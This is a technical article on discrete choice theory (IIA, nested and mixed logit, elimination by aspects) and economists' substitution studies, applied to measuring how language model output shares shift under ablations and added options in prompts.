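Two options count as similar here if the odds between them stay the same whatever else is on the list. In the red bus example, which is famous for breaking IIA, the odds between the two buses stay at one to one whether or not there is a car. The odds between a bus and the car fall from 1 to 0.71 in the example above when a second bus appears. A violation of IIA between two options therefore shows that they belong to different nests.

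The main axiom, Independence of Symmetric Alternatives, says that adding a third option $x$ must not change the odds between $a$ and $b$ if $x$ is similar to both or to neither. Full IIA also requires the odds to stay the same when $x$ is similar to only one of them. Dropping that requirement lets a blue bus take proportionally more share from a red bus than from a car.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that, if at least three options are mutually dissimilar, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they follow a two-step rule with nests. Only one division into nests fits, except in a degenerate case where the nests make no difference. The axiom also makes similarity transitive, so if $a$ is similar to $x$ and $x$ is similar to $b$, then $a$ is similar to $b$. Without transitivity, the groups could overlap.

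This two-step rule is more general than nested logit because a nest's attraction can be any function of the options in it. For instance, the most noticeable option might determine how often people pick the nest, as when a shop displays an expensive product to draw buyers towards a moderately priced one. One can still find the nests in that case, although no single $\lambda$ describes how the options compete.

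Three options can also be enough to show that the rule fails. Either at least two of them share a nest or all three are in different nests, and in both cases at least one pair must have the same odds when all three are offered as when only that pair is offered. If the odds change for all three pairs, no division into nests is correct.

If a chooser satisfies IIA everywhere, all the options belong to a single nest. A researcher who masks tokens while holding the logits fixed would get this result from any language model, whatever the tokens mean.

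#### The lists one needs

To test whether two options are similar, one has to see them together on at least two different lists. With three options, the full list and the three pairs are enough for every comparison. The theory assumes data on all possible lists, and ten options make 1,013 lists of two or more. Fewer lists can be enough, but they must add and remove the options that would expose a difference. For example, the odds between a bus and a car won't reveal the bus nest if the second bus is on every list. More observations of the same list reduce sampling error but don't reveal the nest.

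Measured odds are never exactly constant, so Kovach and Tserenjigmid use the average squared change in log-odds between lists as a distance between options. Grouping the options whose distance falls below a threshold gives one candidate division, and raising the threshold gives coarser ones. There are 877 ways to divide seven options into groups, but this procedure leaves at most seven divisions to compare.

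They then score each candidate by adding two penalties. The first measures how much the odds shift between options in the same proposed nest. Used alone, it would be zero whenever every option had its own nest, because no nest would contain a pair to compare. The second measures how much the odds between two nests shift when the options offered in both stay the same and something else changes. In the bus example, putting all three vehicles in separate nests incurs the second penalty, because the blue bus's arrival shifts the odds between the red bus and the car. Putting the red bus in a nest with the car incurs the first. Only putting the two buses in one nest and the car in another incurs neither.

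In 2,400 simulated trials with six options in two nests of three, the method always recovered the nests when the noise was small. At the highest noise level, it still recovered them in 391 of 400 trials. But every simulated chooser had nests, so these trials don't show how the method behaves when there are none. A language model may well have no nests, since its options can share features in several overlapping ways.

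### Mixed logit

Commuters might also switch from one bus to another because some people like buses and others like cars. Even if each person's choices satisfied IIA, the town's combined choices would still violate it. When the blue bus stops running, most of its riders are people who like buses, and their next choice is usually the red bus.

Mixed logit, as McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, define it, averages ordinary logits over such people:

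$$P(i)=\int \frac{\exp(\alpha^\top x_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\alpha^\top x_j)}\,dG(\alpha).$$

Here $x_i$ lists the characteristics of option $i$, $\alpha$ is the vector of weights a person gives them, and $G$ is the distribution of $\alpha$ in the population. If there are only a few types of people, the integral becomes a weighted sum, and economists call the result a latent class model.

McFadden and Train prove that mixed logit can approximate a wide range of choice models. Suppose each person picks the option with the highest utility, where utility is a bounded, continuous function of the option's characteristics and the person's, and ties have probability zero. Then for any margin of error, some mixed logit gives shares within that margin of the true shares on every list under consideration. The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial and adds a small Gumbel disturbance to each option's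 utility. Each person's choice probabilities then follow an ordinary logit, and averaging them over people gives the mixed logit.

The theorem doesn't specify how many terms the polynomial needs or which distribution of tastes to try, and McFadden and Train note that the data may not determine a unique answer. The theorem also allows the researcher to construct new characteristics, such as the square of a price. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) find that when the characteristics are fixed, a mixed logit can approximate every random utility model if and only if the options' characteristic vectors are affinely independent, which means that no vector is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one.

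Three products that differ only in price, at 1, 2 and 3 dollars, fail this condition because the middle price is the average of the other two. If utility is linear in price, the middle product's utility is always halfway between those of the other two, so the model gives each person at most a one-third chance of choosing it. Its predicted share in any mixture of people is therefore also at most a third, even if everyone in the real population prefers it. Adding the square of the price as a second characteristic removes this limit.

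The integrand is the same expression that a language model computes at its last step, with output vectors as the characteristics and the final activation as the tastes, so Chang and colleagues' condition applies directly. A space with $d$ dimensions contains at most $d+1$ affinely independent vectors, so a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens cannot satisfy the condition when activations have only a few thousand entries. A dozen candidate answers would ordinarily satisfy it, so for small sets of options, an average over prompts could in principle match almost any substitution pattern that utility-maximising choosers would produce.

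A mixed logit can't match one pattern, in which removing an option lowers the share of a similar one, as in the nest with $\lambda=2$. Removing an option raises the share of every other option within each logit, so each one's average across the logits must rise too. If a similar option does lose share, the logits themselves must have changed.

#### Types of people in preference data

Ignoring this kind of mixture has caused problems in training language models. Developers usually have people choose between possible responses, then fit a plain logit to the choices to score each response. Xu and colleagues considered lists with one response from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and three from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. The fitted scores favoured GPT-3.5 even when a large majority of people preferred GPT-4's style.

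Suppose 70% of people prefer the informative style and are indifferent among the three examples of it. Each example gets about 23% of the choices, while the concise response gets 30%, so a plain logit gives the concise response a higher score. In a model with two types of people, the three similar responses would split only the 70%. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) has since built a mixed logit into preference training, although in its version people vary in how strongly they prefer one response to another.

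### Averaging a language model over contexts

Averaging a language model's shares over many prompts gives a mixed logit, with prompts in place of people.

Suppose half the prompts are about pets and half are about transport, and the model's shares are those in the first two rows below.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about pets | 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Prompts about transport | 5% | 5% | 50% | 40% |
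| Average share | 27.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Diversion from cat, small cut in its logit | – | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Proportional substitution on average shares | – | 31% | 38% | 31% |

Now lower cat's logit by a small amount $\delta$ in every prompt. Writing $i$ for cat, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ for the shares in one prompt, cat loses $\delta s_i(1-s_i)$ there and option $j$ gains $\delta s_is_j$. Averaging both over prompts and dividing gives the diversion ratio

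$$D_{ij}=\frac{E[s_is_j]}{E[s_i(1-s_i)]}.$$

For dog, the numerator is the average of $0.50\times0.40$ and $0.05\times0.05$, or 0.101. The denominator is the average of $0.50\times0.50$ and $0.05\times0.95$, or 0.149. Dog therefore gains 68% of what cat loses, more than twice the 31% predicted from the average shares. Car gains only 17%, although its average share is higher than dog's.

The gains here follow from the output formula alone. Within each prompt, dog, car and bus gain in proportion to their shares. Dog gains the most on average because most of the share cat loses comes from prompts where dog's share is also high. In general, an option gains more than its average share would predict when its share and cat's tend to be high in the same prompts.

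The formula uses only numbers from the model before the intervention. An experimenter could have calculated the 68% from a table of ordinary outputs, so lowering cat's logit and observing the 68% adds no information. The pattern may still be evidence about the model, since it shows that the same contexts favour cat and dog, but that evidence was already in the original shares. An intervention becomes informative when its results differ from this calculation. In the pet prompts, for example, dog gains 80% of cat's loss under proportional substitution. If dog gained 95% after an intervention in an earlier layer, the extra 15 points would have to come from changes in the other logits.

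Economists rarely have this baseline, so they have to infer unobserved differences in taste from prices, repeated choices or surveys. *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data Alone* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2023) does this by combining people's first choices with some of their second choices, without needing product characteristics.

#### The average depends on the prompts and on the intervention

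If only 10% of the prompts were about pets, the same model's diversion from cat to dog would fall from 68% to 33%, slightly below the 37% going to car. Dog would still get more than the 9% that proportional substitution predicts from the new average shares, so the excess over that prediction is a better sign of grouping than the ranking of diversions. But the size of this excess also depends on the mix of prompts.

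Average diversion ratios also depend on the kind of intervention. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, split an average diversion ratio into each individual's ratio and that individual's weight. Whether a product becomes more expensive, gets worse or is removed affects the weights but not the individual ratios. A small cut in cat's logit weights each prompt by $s_i(1-s_i)$, while removing cat weights it by $s_i$, the whole share that the prompt gave to cat. In the example, removal would send 73% of cat's share to dog, 14% to car and 13% to bus, which differs from the split under a small cut even though the model groups the options in the same way.

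Slides from the *2022 Federal Trade Commission Microeconomics Conference* (2022) add that a price change gives more weight to people who are more sensitive to price. Similarly, an ablation may lower cat's logit more in some prompts than in others. If it lowered the logit twice as much in the transport prompts, the diversion to dog would be 59%.

#### Nests that appear only in the average

The test for nests can give a misleading result in the same example. In the average shares, the odds of cat against dog are 1.22. Masking bus in every prompt and averaging again barely changes them, to 1.21. But masking dog raises the odds of cat against car from 1 to 1.45. By Kovach and Tserenjigmid's criterion, cat and dog very nearly count as similar, while cat and car do not.

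Yet each prompt satisfies IIA exactly, and within a prompt the test would put all four words in one nest. The apparent boundary between animals and vehicles comes entirely from the difference between the two sets of prompts. Testing one prompt at a time distinguishes this averaging effect from real nesting. If deleting dog from the list in a fixed prompt and rerunning the model changes cat's odds against car, averaging can't be the reason.

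### Options that belong to several groups

Paris and Lyon are both in France, and Paris and Berlin are both capitals, but Lyon and Berlin share neither trait. If an intervention study found Paris similar to each of the other two, a division into nests would also have to make Lyon and Berlin similar, because nests can't overlap.

Adding more levels doesn't solve this. Suppose Munich is the fourth option and the tree first divides the cities by country. Paris is then close to Lyon, but no closer to Berlin than to Munich. If the tree first divides them by whether they are capitals, Paris is close to Berlin, but no closer to Lyon than to Munich. A tree has to put one attribute first, and nothing about the cities determines which attribute that should be.

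Some economists therefore use cross-nested logit, in which an option can belong partly to one nest and partly to another. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that, without restrictions on the nests and parameters, this model can reproduce any set of choice probabilities in which every option on a list has some chance of being chosen. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the nests exist. The data can contradict the model only if the researcher restricts it first, for example by fixing the nests before looking at the shares.

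#### Elimination by aspects

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposes a different account. Each option is a collection of aspects, such as being in France or being a capital. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its value, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option remains. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, since they can't eliminate anything.

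If $u(a)$ is the value of aspect $a$, and $R_a$ contains the options on the list $R$ that have it, the probability of choosing $i$ is

$$P(i\mid R)=\frac{\sum_{a\in i}u(a)\,P(i\mid R_a)}{\sum_b u(b)},$$

where the sum in the denominator covers every aspect that some but not all options on the list have.

If the four cities have the aspects "in France", "in Germany", "capital" and "not a capital", each with a value of 1, every city has a share of 25%. If Paris leaves the list, choosing "in France" leaves only Lyon, and choosing "capital" leaves only Berlin. Choosing "in Germany" leaves Berlin and Munich, which split that aspect's probability equally, and choosing "not a capital" leaves Lyon and Munich, which do the same.

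| | Paris | Lyon | Berlin | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Paris withdrawn | – | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Value of "in France" halved | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Lyon and Berlin each gain half of the share that Paris lost, and Munich, which has nothing in common with Paris, gains none. A tree with Paris, Lyon and Berlin in one nest and Munich in another could reproduce this single result. But when Munich leaves instead, its share should go only to Lyon and Berlin, and that tree would also give some to Paris. Showing that no tree fits takes several withdrawals.

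The last row shows the other kind of intervention, halving the value of "in France". This lowers the shares of both Paris and Lyon, although the same aspect caused Lyon to gain part of Paris's share when Paris was removed.

Gul and colleagues offer a simpler rule for overlapping attributes. The chooser picks one attribute and then immediately picks an option, with probability proportional to how strongly each option has that attribute. If the strengths are equal, this rule gives the same shares as elimination by aspects when Paris is removed.

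#### Telling the models apart

At its output, a transformer scores all the tokens together rather than eliminating candidates one aspect at a time. Elimination by aspects is useful here as a description of shares, which may not be enough to identify the process behind them. Batley and Daly show that elimination by aspects can produce the same probabilities as nested logit when the aspects form a tree, but they find no such equivalence when nests overlap. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, extend the result to trees of any depth. They also fit overlapping nests into a tree, but they do so by entering an option separately in every nest it partly belongs to.

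Kovach and Tserenjigmid, on the other hand, describe elimination by aspects and nested logit as having no cases in common. Most of the conflict is only apparent, because Kohli and Jedidi choose parameters to match the probabilities on a given list, whereas Kovach and Tserenjigmid require one set of parameters to work on every list.

In the bus example, suppose the shared aspect "bus" has a value of 0.586, each bus's own distinguishing aspect 0.414, and the car 1. Elimination by aspects gives the same shares as the nested logit with $\lambda=0.5$ when there are one or two buses. With three buses, nested logit predicts that the buses will have 63.4% of passengers between them, and elimination by aspects predicts 64.6%. To detect this gap, an experiment would have to include three buses and measure the shares precisely.

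Both models also imply that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one, as long as no $\lambda$ exceeds one. If adding an option to the list in a language model's prompt raises the share of an existing option, one can reject both logit models without estimating any parameters.

Elimination by aspects is hard to fit when nobody knows the aspects in advance. Any group of some but not all of the options could share an aspect, so there are 14 possible aspects for four options and 1,022 for ten. Kohli and Jedidi suggest simpler versions for when a tree is too restrictive but the full model has too many parameters. With a language model, a researcher could also shorten the list by using features found inside the model, such as one that is active on national capitals, as the candidate aspects. The researcher could estimate the aspects' values by withdrawing options from the prompt,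 then weaken each feature to check whether the options that have it lose share together.

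## How economists measure substitution, and what goes wrong

Economists can't observe utilities directly, so they wait for something in a market to change, or change it themselves, and count where the buyers go. Much of this work is for merger reviews. When two competing firms merge, some of the buyers who leave one product after a price rise move to another product that the same company now owns, so the company loses less by raising the price. The diversion ratio is the share of departing buyers who switch to that other product.

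### Price changes, surveys and removals

The simplest estimate of a diversion ratio divides one product's gain in sales by another's loss. If a brand of coffee raises its price and loses 100 sales a week, and a rival gains 30, the diversion ratio to that rival is 30%. This works only if nothing else affected sales. Shops may raise prices when demand is strong, and Conlon and Mortimer warn that diversion ratios estimated from such price changes are unreliable. Small price changes also move few buyers, so ordinary variation in sales can hide the effect.

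For the second reason, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority usually asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed, rather than what they would do if it charged slightly more. Everyone who uses the store can answer that question. Researchers can measure the same thing from behavior rather than survey answers by removing a product and recording what people choose instead.

Economists also report cross-elasticities. The cross-elasticity of product $k$ with respect to the price of product $j$ is the percentage change in $k$'s share when $j$'s price rises by 1%. Cross-elasticities can rank substitutes differently from diversion ratios. In an example from Conlon and Mortimer, one substitute has a 10% share and a cross-elasticity of 0.03, and another has a 35% share and a cross-elasticity of 0.01. The second gains more buyers, because 0.01% of 35% is more than 0.03% of 10%.

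Plain logit makes all the cross-elasticities with respect to one product equal. Suppose each extra dollar lowers a product's utility by $\alpha$. When $j$'s price $p_j$ rises slightly, every other share grows at the same percentage rate, and the cross-elasticity is

$$\varepsilon_{jk}=\alpha\,p_j\,s_j .$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $k$. If the blue bus has a quarter of the passengers, a fare of two dollars and $\alpha=1$, a 1% fare rise raises the car's share and the red bus's share by 0.5% each. An economist who fitted plain logit would report equal cross-elasticities even if every passenger who left the blue bus took the red one, because the formula makes them equal whatever value of $\alpha$ is estimated from the data.

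The resulting errors can be large. In simulated data that mimic the cereal market, Conlon and Mortimer found that plain logit predicted that, on average, 10% of a product's lost buyers would switch to its closest substitute and 53% would buy nothing. A mixed logit fitted to the same data gave 15% and 37%.

Equal percentage gains are just as uninformative in a language model, but a researcher can record the other logits instead of assuming they stayed fixed. For small changes, the difference between two options' percentage gains is approximately the change in the log-odds between them.

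### Taking snacks out of vending machines

Conlon and Mortimer worked with a Chicago vending company to remove four popular snacks, one at a time, from 66 machines in office buildings. Snickers, Peanut M&M's, Zoo Animal Crackers and Famous Amos cookies were each unavailable for two and a half to three weeks. The company removed a snack from all of a client's machines at once, since people might otherwise have gone to another floor to find it. This left no unaffected machines in the same building, so Conlon and Mortimer had to use other weeks for comparison.

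While Snickers was missing, average weekly sales of Peanut M&M's rose from 310 to 473 and those of Twix from 169 to 294. But total sales also rose, from 4,892 to 5,358, which removing a popular product can't explain. Demand was higher in those weeks, so some of the apparent substitution had nothing to do with Snickers. Without a correction for this, the positive diversion ratios totaled more than 300%, and nearly half of the products had negative ones.

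Conlon and Mortimer therefore chose comparison weeks in which total sales were consistent with a removal. Even then, Nestlé's non-chocolate sweets seemed to pick up 89.5% of the lost Snickers sales, compared with 41.2% for Twix. The Nestlé figure came from only three machine-weeks, in which Snickers lost about 10.5 sales and the sweets gained 9.4. When Conlon and Mortimer also required the diversion ratios to be non-negative and to add up to 100%, including people who bought nothing, the estimates fell to 0.7% for the sweets and 15.9% for Twix. They added a weak prior based on proportional substitution, but most of the drop came from requiring the ratios to add up to 100%.

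Accidental stock-outs offer similar evidence without an experiment, but products are more likely to run out when demand is high. In earlier work, Conlon and Mortimer showed that researchers can treat the timing of a stock-out as random after accounting for inventory and demand.

Total sales in a market can change from week to week, but a researcher can run a language model on the same prompt with and without an intervention, and the shares across its whole vocabulary always add up to one. A list of candidate answers rarely covers the whole vocabulary, however. If "Beijing" loses 50 percentage points of share and only 20 go to other cities on the list, a researcher who rescales the listed shares to 100% will overstate how much those cities replace it. The results should therefore include the share going to all other tokens, just as a market study should include people who buy nothing.

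### Hospitals closed by disasters

Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, tested whether models fitted to earlier admissions could predict where patients would go after an earthquake, two tornadoes and Superstorm Sandy closed six American hospitals. They fitted eight kinds of logit model for each closure and compared the predictions with 94 observed diversion ratios. Each ratio is a remaining hospital's gain in share divided by the closed hospital's former share.

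All eight models underpredicted the large diversions. One of the most flexible models grouped patients by postcode, severity, age and diagnosis. When a hospital took 20% of the displaced patients, this model predicted about 15% on average. It was the best of the eight at predicting individual patients' choices, but it predicted diversion about as well as a much simpler model based on travel time and each hospital's general popularity.

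A possible reason is that the closed hospital's patients disliked travelling more than other patients with similar records. When Raval and colleagues used a mixed logit to let the dislike of travel vary between patients, the underprediction shrank by 20 to 25%. A companion paper, *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021), found that machine learning predicted choices after the closures better than traditional models did, although its advantage shrank.

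Simulated markets show a similar gap between fitting choices and predicting substitution. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) found that nested and mixed logit matched simulated shares better than plain logit but did not estimate price elasticities any more accurately. A formula that reproduces a language model's answers to ordinary prompts may likewise fail to predict the effect of an ablation. A researcher has to test the formula on interventions that were not used to fit it.

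The hospital closures also led doctors to move, in addition to removing options. When NYU Langone closed, the flexible model predicted that Lenox Hill Hospital would take 7% of the displaced patients, but it took 20%. Many of NYU's doctors had moved there, and after the storm Lenox Hill accounted for 45% of the admissions by NYU's regular doctors. Patients may have followed their doctors rather than chosen the most similar hospital.

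Deleting an answer from a prompt can have side effects too, because it shortens the list and moves other answers to new positions. The logits show which answers gained support, but not why. Deleting an unrelated answer from the same position would help separate the effects of shortening the list from those of similarity.

### Predicting substitutes from text and images

Economists usually choose which product characteristics to include in a model, and may miss the ones that matter to buyers. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, instead used embeddings, the lists of numbers that trained neural networks assign to texts or images. They reduced the embeddings to principal components, the main directions along which the products differ, and used a few of these as characteristics in a mixed logit.

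Compiani and colleagues asked people to choose one of ten books, with the order and prices set at random. They then removed the chosen book and asked each person to choose again from the remaining nine. They fitted their models to the first choices of 9,265 people and used the second choices only to check the predicted diversion ratios.

| Information about the books | Reduction in prediction error compared with plain logit |
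|---|---|
| Titles | 4.3% |
| Cover images | 7.0% |
| Genre, year and length | 11.7% |
| Descriptions | 17% |
| Customer reviews | 23% |

The text results in the table use a network called Universal Sentence Encoder, and the image result uses InceptionV3. Simple word counts did worse than the language networks, especially on descriptions and reviews, which may use different words for similar books. Adding cover images or the standard characteristics to the review model didn't improve it.

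The review model still underestimated switching between close substitutes. Of the people who chose *Dopamine Detox*, a self-help book, 35% picked *Don't Believe Everything You Think* as their second choice. The model correctly ranked that book first but predicted only 27%. Of those who chose *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King*, a fantasy novel, 28% switched to another book in the same series, but the model predicted 10% and ranked three mysteries above it. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody had to buy a book.

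Compiani and colleagues then applied the method to 40 product categories on Amazon. The average predicted diversion to a product's closest substitute was 47%, compared with 22% under plain logit, but they had no second-choice data to check whether 47% was right. It was also hard to guess which data would work best, as images had more weight than text in only two of the five clothing categories.

A language model's output vectors are also embeddings, so the distances between them could be used to predict substitution. But those distances may give too much weight to differences that don't matter for a particular question. In the book study, the best model based on descriptions used the first and fifth principal components, so the directions with the most variation weren't always the most useful. In an earlier version of that work, a model that tied substitution directly to distances between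 embeddings did worse than mixed logit. Predictions based on output vectors therefore need to be tested with interventions that could prove them wrong.

### Testing whether a group is a submarket

In *Testing Competitive Market Structures* (Urban, Johnson and Hauser, 1984), a group of products counts as a submarket if buyers stay within it more often than proportional substitution predicts when their favourite is deleted. If the favourite is $j$ and the proposed group is $G$, the predicted fraction who stay is

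$$\frac{\sum_{k\in G,\;k\ne j}s_k}{1-s_j}.$$

The book experiment provides the second choices that this test needs. In the table below, the plain logit predictions stand in for proportional substitution.

| Deleted favourite | Chose the same genre again | Plain logit prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* (self-help) | 60% | 25% |
| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 63% | 36% |
| *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King* (fantasy) | 52% | 17% |

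All three genres pass the test easily on these deletions, but a group can pass even if one of its members belongs elsewhere. *The Ritual*, which the study labels a mystery, was the second choice of 5.6% of people who had picked *Please Tell Me*, slightly below the 5.9% that plain logit predicted. Among those who had picked the fantasy novel, it was the second choice of 8.2%, compared with a prediction of 5.3%. It may be closer to fantasy, although the extra share is only about a dozen people.

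Novak and Stangor (1987), in *Testing Competitive Market Structures*, extended the approach with a general statistical method for analysing tables of first and second choices. *Competitive Market Structures* raises a different objection. Tests for submarkets assume that brands in a group compete because they share features, which may be wrong if people switch brands for variety.

Asking a language model for a second answer after its first raises a similar problem, because the first answer is now part of the prompt and may affect the second. Deleting the favourite from the list and asking again in a new prompt avoids this. Masking the favourite's token instead won't work, because the remaining shares then all grow by the same proportion and no group can pass the test.

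### Tests of IIA and the choice of nests

Second choices are often unavailable, so Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed a test in 1984 that doesn't need them. An economist fits plain logit to all the options, then drops one option and everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimated weights should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

$$H=(b_r-b_f)^\top\,(V_r-V_f)^{-1}\,(b_r-b_f),$$

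where $b_f$ and $b_r$ are the weights from the full and reduced data, and $V_f$ and $V_r$ are their estimated variances and covariances. A large value is evidence against IIA.

The test can be unreliable because it depends on a difference between two estimated variances. The reduced data should give the less precise estimate, but by chance the estimated variances can show the opposite. Suppose there is one weight, estimated at 0.50 with a variance of 0.010 in the full data and at 0.62 with a variance of 0.009 in the reduced data. Then $H$ is −14.4, although a squared difference divided by a variance can't be negative. The result can also depend on which option the economist drops. A rejection of IIA doesn't show which options are similar, because the cause may be a missing characteristic or a badly chosen formula for utility.

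A researcher with access to the logits can skip the estimated weights and compare a pair's log-odds before and after removing another option. The log-odds will nearly always change, because the prompt is different and the logits are recorded precisely. Comparing the size of the change with changes for other pairs and after control deletions is therefore more useful than testing whether it is exactly zero.

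Nests chosen by the analyst can hide close substitutes. Conlon and Mortimer put all the cars on sale in one nest and the option of not buying in another. This gave a reasonable estimate of how many people would stop buying, but the model couldn't make a Toyota Camry more similar to a Honda Accord than to any other car. With the simulated cereals, the same approach agreed with mixed logit on the closest substitute only 64% of the time, mostly because it couldn't separate mushy cereals from the rest. Similarly, a researcher who adds up a language model's shares for "cities" and "countries" before analysing them can't discover that capital cities behave differently from other cities. Keeping the results for individual tokens lets the researcher try other groupings.

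When a product gets worse in a nested logit, all the products outside its nest gain share by the same percentage, while those in its nest usually gain by more. An economist could therefore, in principle, learn the nests by changing one product at a time. But markets rarely provide that many clean changes, and an economist searching through the many possible groupings can mistake noise for structure.

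Language models make it much easier to run enough interventions, but the search problem remains. A researcher can choose the groups using one set of prompts and interventions, then test them on another.

### Which attribute changed, and by how much

An average diversion ratio can depend on what makes buyers leave a product. In a mixed logit fitted to US car sales, Conlon and Mortimer found that about 20% of the buyers who left a car after a small price rise bought no car. The figure was about 15% after a small cut in quality or the removal of the car. Buyers with low incomes reacted more strongly to price and were also more likely to go without a car.

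Measured substitution also depends on the size of the price change. In a thought experiment by Conlon and Mortimer, each 1% rise in the price of a Toyota Prius cuts demand by 1%. After a small rise, 90% of the buyers who leave choose a Honda Civic. If the price rises until nobody buys a Prius, the Civic's share of all the buyers who left is 59%, because those who leave at higher prices are more likely to choose a Tesla or no car. If demand is four times as sensitive to price, that share is 72%, because more buyers leave at lower prices, even though the proportion switching to a Civic at each price is the same.

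The strength of an ablation can change the average diversion ratio across prompts in the same way, but it can't change the ratios within a single prompt if only one logit falls. So if, on the same prompt, dog picks up 40% of cat's lost share when a feature is half suppressed and 60% when it is fully suppressed, the intervention must also have changed the other logits relative to one another.

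## Experiments that add or remove options in the prompt

Softmax keeps the odds between two options fixed only while their logits stay fixed. A language model answering a multiple-choice question usually reads the list of options as part of its prompt, so a longer list is a different input. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final activation on prompt $x$, and $x'$ for the same prompt with one more option listed. At a temperature of one, the log-odds shift between options $i$ and $j$ is

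$$\Delta\log\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}=(\gamma_i-\gamma_j)^\top\big(\lambda(x')-\lambda(x)\big),$$

and nothing forces this to be zero. It would be zero if the model scored each option in a separate run and software then applied softmax to the scores, because a new option would leave the old scores alone. Whether a system obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) across lists therefore depends on whether the options can affect one another before the softmax.

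### Adding one option at a time

In October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested this on the commercial model Jev in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option rather than generated text. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to one version of the model. The texts came from BANKING77 and CLINC150, which contain user requests sorted by what the user wants, and from AG News, which contains news items sorted by topic.

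For each of 2,500 texts, they paired the right answer with the wrong answer that Jev had rated highest in an earlier run. They asked Jev to choose between these two, then added a third option and recorded how the log-odds between the original two changed. They averaged over both orders of the original pair to cancel the effects of position. Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01, which makes log-odds unreliable when a probability is near zero, so they analyzed shifts only for the 647 texts on which both answers had a probability of at least 5%.

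Jev also returns slightly different probabilities when someone repeats the same call. This noise would make the average size of the shifts positive even if the third option did nothing. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every list twice. If $\Delta L$ is the log-odds shift, and $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the differences between the two runs of the three-option and two-option lists, they computed

$$y=(\Delta L)^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2}.$$

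The noise variance in $\Delta L$ is the sum of the variances for one run of each list. The difference between two runs of the same list has twice that list's variance, so subtracting half the sum of the squared differences removes, on average, what the noise added to $(\Delta L)^2$. The square root of the average $y$ is the typical size of the real shift.

The table gives the results for the two collections of user requests. A positive average means that the odds moved towards the right answer.

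| Added option | Typical size of shift | Average shift, option listed last | Average shift, option listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic from another field | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Label similar to the right answer | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Label similar to the wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

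Adding a news topic to the possible reasons for a bank customer's message changed the odds by about 22% on a typical text, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17. The unrelated topics raised the odds on some texts and lowered them on others, so the average shift was close to zero. A shift is evidence of grouping only if its direction depends on which option the new one resembles.

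Adding labels similar to the wrong answer moved the odds towards the right answer, as expected if the added labels took share mainly from the option they resembled. By the same reasoning, labels similar to the right answer should have moved the odds towards the wrong one. Instead, their average shift was indistinguishable from zero when they came last, and favoured the right answer when they came first. One possible reason is that Rajput and colleagues picked the similar labels with a separate embedding network, and Jev may not represent the same labels as similar.

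### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

The paraphrases gave a clearer result. With two options, the right answer had an average share of 0.656 and the wrong answer 0.344. If an added paraphrase of the wrong answer were as attractive as the original wording, the right answer's share would fall to about 0.49 under Luce's rule. Under elimination by aspects, it would stay at 0.656, and the two wordings would split the wrong answer's share equally. With the paraphrase added, the right answer had a share of 0.640, the original wording 0.236 and the paraphrase 0.124. About 87% of the paraphrase's share came from the original wording, compared with 34% under proportional substitution.

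The prediction of 0.49 is a little too low for Luce's rule, because the paraphrase was evidently less attractive than the original. Using the observed ratio between the two wordings, the rule would predict about 0.56, which is still far too low. Averaging over texts can't explain the gap either, because Rajput and colleagues calculated the log-odds shift separately for each text. The average shift was +0.365, whereas IIA requires a shift of zero for every text.

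Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev treats a paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original wording, since the paraphrase got only a third of their combined share. A simpler explanation may be that the two wordings differ in utility, which nested logit allows even when options are nearly perfect substitutes. Fitting that model to the average shares gives a dissimilarity parameter of about 0.17, where zero means perfect substitutes and one means plain logit. This estimate is rough, and they leave a proper fit to future work. The estimate is consistent with their finding that the paraphrase outscored the original wording on a quarter of the texts. A language model drafted the paraphrases and no person reviewed them, so some may also differ slightly in meaning.

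### Large shifts without grouping

Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two smaller models. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then normalises the scores. Qwen3.5-4B-Base reads the whole list in its prompt, and they used the probability it gave each option's name. The last two columns show how the paraphrase changed the log-odds of the right answer against the original wording alone and against both wordings together.

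| | Typical shift from one added option | Against the original wording | Against both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule, equally attractive wordings | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects, same assumption | – | +0.69 | 0 |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00 | −0.56 |
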